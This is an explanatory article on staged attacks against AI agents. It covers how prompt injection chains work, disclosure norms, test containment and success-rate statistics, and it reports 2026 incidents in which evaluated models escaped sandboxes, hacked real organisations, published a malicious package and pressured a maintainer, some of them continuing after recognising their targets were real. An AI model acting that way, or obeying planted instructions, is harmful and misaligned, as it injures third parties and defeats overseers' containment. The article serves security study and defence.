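# Security demonstrations of AI agent vulnerabilities: testing, disclosure, vendor responses and real-world risk

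## What a security demonstration of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, accounts or files so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent can open an inbox, write a reply and send it, whereas a chatbot can only suggest the wording. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views web pages, clicks and types much as its user would. A security demonstration, or controlled demonstration, is an attack that researchers stage against an agent to show that a flaw in it is exploitable, using accounts, data or systems they have permission to test. Security firms and independent researchers carry out these demonstrations, report their findings to the vendor (the company that makes the product) and usually publish the results.

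A sound demonstration shows that an attack can work. Reports often confuse this with the separate questions of how often it works, whether criminals use it and whether anyone has lost anything because of it.

### How text becomes an attack

Many demonstrations rely on prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions.

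Mixing commands with data was a security problem before language models existed. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier on his blog, Schneier on Security, describes how AT&T redesigned the switch and how, from the 1980s, a standard called SS7 sent commands on a separate channel from voices. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name or a search term and the database runs them. Developers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command and which part is the data, so the database engine can never run the data, whatever it contains.

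Language models do not have separate channels for instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page all arrive as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put tags around outside material or train a model to give some instructions priority. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction the underlying technology does not make. He therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query is for SQL injection, though this is still disputed.

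He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security usage, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that an outsider manipulates into misusing its privileges for them. On this view, the danger depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do.

### The four links of an attack

An attack on an agent runs through four links:

1. Untrusted content reaches the agent.
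2. The model follows instructions in that content.
3. A tool or permission carries out the action.
4. The user or owner loses data or control.

In an invented example, a school secretary uses an email assistant that can read the inbox, search the shared drive and send mail. A stranger emails the school a uniform catalogue that includes instructions to the assistant, written in white text on a white background. They tell it to find the list of parents' phone numbers and send it to an outside address. When the secretary asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant opens the catalogue, and the model treats the hidden instructions as part of its task. It finds the list on the shared drive and emails it to the stranger, then gives the secretary an ordinary summary of the mail.

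Breaking any one link in the chain would have protected the list. A mail filter could have blocked the catalogue, the model could have ignored the paragraph, the assistant could have required the secretary's click before writing to a new address, or the school could have kept the list in a folder the assistant had no permission to open. Some demonstrations show only part of the chain. If a researcher gets a model to produce a silly sentence, that shows the model follows planted text, but not whether any tool would have acted on it. MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, writes in its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, that the consequences depend entirely on the system around the model. One product may produce offensive wording, while another that can run code may run an attacker's program.

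OpenAI published a demonstration against its own browser agent that shows an attack from start to finish. A second model, which the company had trained to find attacks, wrote an email to plant in a user's inbox, instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and resigned on the user's behalf. The attack leaked no files, but the user lost control over what was sent in their name. OpenAI also considers the entry points for such attacks practically unlimited, since an agent may encounter hostile text in attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any page it opens.

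Such an attack can be hard to spot afterwards. Beliz Kaleli, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, told Mayne (2026), in *Unit 42 Threat Bulletin*, that an agent directed by an attacker uses its own legitimate permissions, so its actions often look normal and get past existing controls. In the school's logs, for example, the secretary's account sent an attachment, as it does every day. Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks, but the observation follows from how the agent is designed.

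### From a weakness to a victim

Reports on AI security often run together five things that call for quite different responses.

| Term | What exists or has happened | In the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A general kind of fault that recurs across products | Email assistants pass strangers' text and the user's request to one model |
| Vulnerability | An exploitable instance of that fault in a particular product | This assistant, in its current version, will send files to new addresses without asking |
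| Proof of concept | A working example that shows the flaw is exploitable | A researcher sends the catalogue to a test inbox with made-up phone numbers, and the list comes back |
| Attempted attack | A real attacker tries it on people who did not consent | A stranger sends the catalogue to forty schools, and every assistant ignores the hidden paragraph |
| Successful attack with a victim | The attempt works and somebody loses by it | One school's list reaches the stranger |

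Prompt injection is a weakness. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can exploit it in a particular product, alone or with other weaknesses. This follows the definition that VulDB's *Vulnerability* reproduces from the CVE Program, which issues public identifiers for flaws. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, includes an example from GitLab, a platform where software teams keep code and track tasks. In specified versions, starting with 16.0, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a task or bug report with restricted access). GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under this weakness. An entry from August 2026 describes an Amazon toolkit for building agents, where prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before an agent runs commands on the computer.

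People use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest, and official definitions support the looser usage. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CERT/CC quotes, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness in an information system".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguishes proofs of concept from attacks. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines active exploitation as somebody running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, intending to succeed. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count. According to CISA, publishing a proof of concept can make an attack more likely, but it does not show that one has happened or will happen.

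CISA, however, counts both attempted and successful attacks as exploitation. An attack still counts if the code fails because the target is not vulnerable, or if it hits a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract attackers). A flaw can therefore be "exploited in the wild" without ever having had a victim. The definition also fits agents awkwardly because it refers to malicious code, and the uniform catalogue contains only a paragraph of English.

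### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI agent follow a procedure taken from ordinary software, called coordinated disclosure or, often, responsible disclosure. They report the flaw privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. This is a compromise. Publishing before a fix exists lets attackers use the flaw while users have no defence, but keeping it secret leaves users unaware of the risk and may put little pressure on the vendor to act. The best-known organization supporting the procedure is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

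CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure into phases, adapted from ISO/IEC 30111:2019, the international standard on how vendors handle vulnerabilities. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, prioritizes it against other reports, then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch. The parties tell the public about the flaw and the remedy together. Finally, whoever runs the affected systems must install the fix, because publication alone does not protect them.

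A coordinator such as CERT/CC may join when a flaw affects several vendors or when the researcher and vendor are in dispute. The parties usually agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes. Long embargoes are risky because a leak becomes more likely as time passes and more people know, and someone else may find the flaw independently. CERT/CC considers evidence that attackers are already using the flaw a strong reason to publish sooner. It offers no formula for the right delay and calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one whose requirements are incomplete and contradictory.

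Evidence suggests that coordinated disclosure works for ordinary software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, cites research in which disclosure by outsiders improved security across industries and made companies release patches much faster. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process.

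A disclosure policy is a vendor's published rules on how to report flaws, what researchers may test and which flaws count. Vendors' policies on AI flaws vary a good deal. A bug bounty is a programme that pays for valid reports. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* repeats the guide's remark that a bounty is a sign that a vendor handles flaws maturely, though HackerOne hosts such programmes and so has an interest in the idea.

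### Identifiers, scores and the list of exploited flaws

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one specific flaw, which gives scanners and security teams a common name for tracking it. MITRE runs the programme with CISA's sponsorship, and authorised bodies such as vendors, open-source projects and research groups assign the numbers. According to the engineers' association IEEE, the list had more than 230,000 entries as of 2025.

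The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates from 0 to 10 how severe a flaw would be if somebody exploited it. Even a score of 9 does not indicate whether any attacker has shown interest in the flaw.

The KEV catalogue is CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. The catalogue contains only a small share of all known vulnerabilities. *BOD 22-01*, an earlier CISA order to federal agencies, relied on a study of data going back to 2019, which found that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. CISA (2026) updated that order in June 2026, and federal agencies must now set their priorities by four factors: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much technical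 damage the exploit causes. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the change steers agencies towards real-world risk and away from CVSS scores.

An AI agent flaw without a CVE cannot appear in the KEV catalogue, even if attackers have used it to harm many people, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe to ignore.

### Where AI flaws strain the system

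This system relies on flaws being reproducible. An engineer who repeats the researcher's steps on the same version of a program will normally see the same failure, and will no longer see it after the patch. But a model's behaviour varies between runs, so the school's assistant might send the list on Monday and not send it on Tuesday in response to an identical email. According to Longpre and colleagues, machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes it hard to judge whether a report is valid. MITRE therefore advises testers to run the same case several times and to test again whenever the developer changes the model.

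Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change them without a version number that users would notice. If an attack stops working a week after the report, the researcher may not be able to tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the attack failed by chance.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and unstructured. One public testing event, held at the hacking conference DEF CON 32, tried to remedy this by having participants prepare statistically valid reports and an independent panel settle disputes. It showed that structured reporting is feasible at an event built for it, but not that it would work for reports sent to a company's security inbox.

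The CVE system also assumes that a flaw belongs to one product. According to NIST (2022), the main purpose of a CVE is to identify a unique vulnerability and tie it to specific versions of a code base. IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* says that engineers must be able to fix the flaw separately from others and that it must affect a single codebase, with a separate CVE for each further product. The GitLab flaw fits well enough because it affected a listed, finite set of versions. But the underlying problem, that a model may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read, is common to the whole class of models and can't be traced to a line of code.

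According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, but the person who finds it often tells only one vendor. CERT/CC can issue CVEs for AI flaws and alert every affected company, but only if someone reports the flaw to it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. That leaves researchers to notify each vendor separately, using forms that ask for different information.

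## Setting up a test that stays under control

To look for flaws in an agent, a tester has to attack it without hurting anyone. Most of the choices that make this possible come before the first attack, and nearly all of them give up some realism for safety. A test is safest on a system nobody uses, but it is less realistic there than on one that thousands of people depend on.

### The tester's choices

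The easiest system to test is the tester's own. A researcher who installs the school's email assistant on a spare laptop and attacks that copy needs little permission and endangers nobody else's data. But the copy will probably lack the connected services and accumulated access rights that make the school's own assistant dangerous. Many agents also run only on the vendor's servers, so testers have to use the live service for those.

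Testing somebody else's system requires the owner's agreement. The agreement may be a contract for a particular test or a published disclosure policy open to anyone. The model wording in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* allows researchers to test only to inform the organisation about a flaw. Many policies add safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

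Permission to test usually covers only the systems and data of whoever grants it. Under BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use*, for example, researchers may not touch any third party's systems or data, and the consulting firm's safe harbour does not apply if they do. This makes agents hard to test, because they are useful largely for connecting different companies' products. The school's assistant might come from one firm and its shared drive from another, while the mailbox belongs to the school. A full attack crosses all three, but the assistant's vendor can consent only for itself. The tester can ask everyone involved for permission, or demonstrate only the part of the attack that is already permitted.

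Even with permission to test a system, the tester has to choose between test accounts and live ones. The usual rule, as in Material Security's *Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, is to interact only with accounts the tester owns or whose holder has explicitly agreed. Testers often open two accounts and play both attacker and victim. This keeps real users out of the test, but a new inbox with six messages is unlike a busy user's, and the vendor can fairly ask whether the agent would have come across the planted email among thousands of others. Filling the account with invented mail makes the test more realistic.

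The data in those accounts should be invented too, and easy to recognise. If the tester puts a made-up phone number in the parents' list and that number turns up at the outside address, the tester has proof that the data left, and no parent's real details have been exposed. In capture-the-flag exercises, a standard form of hacking test, the tester likewise hides a secret, called the flag, on another machine for the model to retrieve.

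A marker is good evidence only if the agent has no other way of getting it. That condition was not met in a July 2026 incident, described below, involving ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. Most of the agents had the right flag without solving their task, because they could work it out from code published online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Using a new random marker for each run avoids this. But no marker can show how sensitive the real data would have been.

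Limits on network access protect people outside the test. They interfere little with a prompt injection test, since the tester can host the hostile page and the address that receives the stolen data on the same closed network. They interfere more with a test of how well a model can hack. Irregular, a firm that builds test environments for AI companies, argued for controlled internet access in a post quoted by CyberScoop, saying that "without it, threat scenarios lose fidelity" because real attackers use the internet. The argument is reasonable, though Irregular made it while explaining how models in its own tests had reached real companies.

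Before a test starts, it is best to write down a rule for when to stop. AeroGarden's *Responsible Bug Disclosure* policy has a typical rule that a researcher who comes across data must access no more than is needed to demonstrate the flaw. In the school example, the tester would stop at the first real phone number. Nobody would then know how many numbers an attacker could have taken, so the vendor would have to work that out from its own records. When the attacker is an AI agent, someone also needs to be able to halt it, because it can take many more steps while a person is still reading the log.

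Finally, the tester decides what to keep and what to delete. The agent's log, the product version, the times and the marker data are worth keeping because the vendor will need them to check the report. Real personal data should be deleted, but deleting it immediately can leave the vendor unable to tell whose records were exposed. Keeping a list of the records the agent opened, without their contents, usually solves this problem. The tester also has to remove the planted material, because a hostile paragraph left in a shared document could affect someone else's agent that opens it later.

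### CodeWall and McKinsey's chatbot

In early 2026 CodeWall, a start-up selling automated attack testing, used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. Parts of Lilli's web interface required no login, and one of them was open to SQL injection, a long-known type of flaw. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained read and write access to the whole production database, which McKinsey's staff were using, within two hours and without human involvement.

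McKinsey had not hired CodeWall. Paul Price, the start-up's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies, and it picked McKinsey. Price said that following the policy counted "in our view" as explicit authorisation, and that CodeWall requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw. The agent had already accessed the database by then. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, pointed out that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting had confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems.

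CodeWall reports that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 configurations governing how the AI behaved. The agent could write as well as read, so an attacker with the same access could have changed Lilli's instructions and therefore the advice it gave consultants. CodeWall says it made no such change.

How much the agent read is less clear. CodeWall says the agent received live data, starting with a real employee's identifier, and read individual employees' search histories. It also calls the test "verification-only" and says access was limited to what it needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope and impact. Kiledjian could not tell whether the large totals were records the agent had retrieved or row counts inferred from the database, and noted that CodeWall had published no screenshots that would show which.

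McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and reports that it was fixed within hours. The firm's investigation, supported by outside forensics specialists, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

As Kiledjian observes, both accounts could be true, because CodeWall emphasises what was reachable and McKinsey addresses what anyone accessed. McKinsey also limits its assurance to client data. It does not mention employees' search histories or the writable instructions, and it does not say whether its policy authorised the test. The accounts would contradict each other if the agent had opened client material, but CodeWall does not clearly claim that it did.

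By the standards above, this test was loosely controlled. It ran on live accounts and real data, and CodeWall only inferred that it had permission. The first real identifier proved the flaw, but the agent continued until it had established that there were tens of millions of messages. Testers can justify almost any amount of further searching as "determining scope". CodeWall does not say what data it kept or when it deleted the data.

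In CodeWall's favour, an outsider could not have installed a private copy of Lilli, and by CodeWall's account McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall reported the flaw the next day, and McKinsey closed the exposed access points the day after that. The test probably left McKinsey safer, but McKinsey had not clearly agreed to it.

### When a test reaches real systems

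CodeWall attacked its intended target, but during 2026 several AI developers and a government institute found that models in their security tests had acted against organisations that had no part in the exercise. The tests, usually run before a model's release, were meant to measure how well it can hack, and the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users' versions have. Switching them off shows more accurately what the model can do, but the test environment then has to block actions that the safeguards might have prevented.

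OpenAI meant to run ExploitGym in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. It left one opening, an internal service called Artifactory from which models could install software packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection, and in July the models exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get out. They then looked for the benchmark's answers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored material for the attack in an account at another service, which OpenAI did not name.

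Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access a day later.

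OpenAI has since adopted a firmer rule that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also estimates that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Meanwhile, outside investigators kept finding traces of the agents' activity. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, relayed a Reuters report that the agents had used ten more websites to exchange messages. The agents had not hacked these sites, and their posts were closer to spam.

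OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environments, so no model had to break out. Axios later corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to withdraw the word "escape".

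Claude took credentials from an organisation that happened to share its name with a fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude published a harmful software package on a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. A model found the third organisation, a company, after scanning some 9,000 targets. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing before it contacted them.

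The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees a possible improvement across generations, but three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence of a trend.

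Irregular was also running the test in May in which Google's Gemini model accessed the protected systems of three companies. The target was again a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and the model was not supposed to be online. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the relevant labs received notice in late July, according to Irregular. Google confirmed the incidents only in September. Willison (2026) noted that Google had known since July and commented only after The Wall Street Journal contacted it.

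Google thought the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real and did them no damage. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in a statement carried by Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) that Google had made sure the three companies were aware. Stopping limits the harm, but Gemini had already gained access to the companies' systems by then.

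CTech reported that Irregular's engineers invented the company and that, through human error, its name matched a real internet domain. Irregular also argued that the domain was not widely known, and that newly registered domains can come to overlap with fictional ones after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes and only one can be the real one. The cause matters because repeated checks on an environment help only if the overlap appeared after the test was designed. Web addresses ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing, would have avoided the collision, though a model might then have recognised that the environment was fake.

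In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test as running with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so no closed network separated the model from the maintainer.

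The institute found that no harm had resulted, and a spokesperson told The Record that it had notified the people and platforms affected. In its first report, in August, the institute named the models and gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them. The Record contrasted this with Irregular's post, which gave no total. The institute also replayed the scenario after telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often described such an attack as harmful.

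### Consent, containment and reversibility

A test is controlled if the people it could affect have agreed to it, the agent cannot reach anyone else, and the tester can undo what the agent does. Everyone in these cases meant to improve security, but the security company whose credentials Claude took still had to deal with the same loss a criminal would have caused.

A test must have consent from the owner of each system the agent touches. CodeWall arguably had that consent. Nobody had asked the organisations affected by the labs' evaluations, and The Record raises the possibility that such incidents breach computer misuse or data protection law.

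Containment has to work even when the agent does something its tester did not expect. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it, and the institute's replays are a strong reason not to rely on the model's own judgement to contain it. Testers have to close the network itself, check that it is closed before the run, and keep monitoring during it. Anthropic acknowledged that validating the internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find its problem sooner. OpenAI's problem was harder to prevent, because its sandbox had been tested and the models still found previously unknown flaws. A single barrier is not enough for models this capable, and OpenAI now recommends several independent ones.

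Reversibility is the easiest of the three to overestimate. A tester can restore a test account from a backup and discard a made-up phone number, but can't undo an agent's reading of real data. Removing a package from a registry doesn't help the 15 machines that have already run it. Material that agents leave behind can also restart a problem. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI run regained administrator access using key material they found in a shared cache, where earlier agents had left it.

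## Showing that the attack works, and how often

A researcher who has kept a test under control still has to convince the vendor that the attack works. The usual evidence is a screen recording that shows the school's assistant opening the uniform catalogue and the invented phone numbers arriving in an outside inbox a minute later. A genuine recording proves that the attack is possible, even if later attempts fail. But results vary between runs, and people tend to publish the run that worked. The recording may show the first attempt or the fortieth, so it is very weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

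### What to record

Other people can judge a demonstration, and try to repeat it, if the researcher writes down the conditions and counts every attempt. For the school's assistant, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the school's assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2, model version dated 3 March, tests run on 10 and 11 March |
| Settings | Factory defaults, with the vendor's filter for suspicious mail switched on |
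| Permissions | Read the inbox, search the shared drive, send mail without asking |
| User's actions | The secretary asks for a summary of recent mail and clicks nothing else |
| Attempts | 40, each in a new session |
| Successes | 14 |
| Harm reached | All 200 invented numbers arrived at the outside address |

A model's name is not enough to identify the version. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the earlier model of the same name. Settings and permissions also matter because a vendor will reasonably treat an attack that works on the default settings differently from one that works only after the researcher has turned off a warning.

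Researchers can easily leave out what the user has to do for an attack to work, because they play the user as well as the attacker. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM team's tests of two commercial agents whose code is not public. One of the agents fixes bugs in software projects. A stranger could plant instructions in a bug report, but nothing happened until the project's owner applied a tag that started the agent. The team therefore listed what a stranger could do separately from what someone with permission to change the code could do.

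IBM's testers had the source code and an isolated copy of the assistant. They thought a determined outsider could have worked out similar information without the code, but they did not test this. They reported no success rates, so their results show that closed commercial agents have such flaws, but not how reliably an attacker could exploit them.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) also points out that planted text sometimes has no effect until the user makes a particular request. The hidden paragraph in the catalogue does nothing if the secretary asks only about tomorrow's meetings, so the record should include the user's exact request.

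Researchers overstate the harm reached more often than any other entry. If an assistant writes "I will now send the list", that doesn't show that it sent the list. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can use a computer's files, browser and messaging accounts, on a real server with live test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. The researchers used a stricter standard, counting an attack as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal came about. Where the goal had a concrete effect, such as a sent email or a payment, they checked the outgoing mail or the transaction records.

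Noting where the failed runs stopped is also useful. If the assistant found the phone list in 20 of the 26 failures but did not send it, the model followed the planted text in far more runs than the 14 that succeeded, and something later in the chain stopped the attack.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. In the table above it is 14 out of 40, or 35%.

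Anthropic published an example from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The employee ran the prompt, which included, among routine set-up steps, instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent carried out these instructions in 24 of 25 retries.

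The observed rate is 96%, but 25 attempts are too few to fix the true rate that closely. The simplest textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 104%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

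(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 25, this comes to (1.037 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.154, or about 80% to 99%. The attack is clearly reliable, but 25 attempts are too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 20% one.

The interval covers only chance variation between runs of the same prompt, and the 96% applies only after the employee has pasted the prompt. The exercise deceived one employee, and Anthropic does not say how many others would have fallen for the email. If one in ten did, the attack would succeed for about 9.6% of the emails sent. The 96% also should not be applied to instructions in a hostile web page or email, which the model has more reason to distrust than instructions from the user.

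### When every attempt fails

Suppose instead that the agent had refused all 25 times. The observed rate would be 0%, but the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. An attack that works 11% of the time fails on any one attempt with probability 0.89, and fails 25 times in a row with probability 0.89²⁵, or about 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result too unlikely to be chance. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, here 12%. To bring the limit down to 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures and no successes.

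Attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains over its predecessor. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. The testers chose the scenarios, and attackers will look for whatever they left out. The result is still good evidence that attacks of the kinds tested now rarely work.

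### Many attempts

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, accounts for repeated attempts with *Success@N*, the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* attempts works.

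The 63% figure holds only if each attempt has a 1% chance of success regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. In practice this is often untrue. A mail filter that blocks the catalogue once will probably block the identical catalogue every time, so sending it to one inbox 100 times is little better than sending it once. A vendor that notices the first few attempts may also close the attacker's account.

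A less obvious error is to treat an average over different tasks as the success rate for each one. CAISI tried attacks with five goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. On average, they worked 57% of the time when CAISI made one attempt at each, and 80% when it made 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each attempt, two attempts would have been enough to pass 80%, and 25 would have succeeded almost always. Some attacks must have worked nearly every time and others almost never, so most of the extra attempts went into attacks that were unlikely to work.

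The results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, follow the same pattern. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Estimating the risk of repeated attempts from an average rate in this way usually exaggerates the danger.

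A benchmark's first-attempt success rate can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. The bug-fixing assistant that IBM tested posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed, and anyone could install it on their own project. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an attacker could practise there until the attack was reliable, then use it once on the real target. The target's owner would see only one attempt, which succeeded.

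### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of public figures, from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

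In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task and the attacker wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. After reading a planted marketing email, the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The published rates are based on 37 of them.

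In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, for an attack success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to someone who cares about the harm itself, such as a missed deadline, whether or not the agent mentions it.

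The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, see what the agent did and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, giving about 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give about 12.8%, four times as high. Both calculations are correct, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a reported percentage.

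Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed the competition, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. However, participants saw only anonymous names for the models, in an order that differed from person to person, so it would have been hard to favour one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that at least one attack worked on every model, and that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

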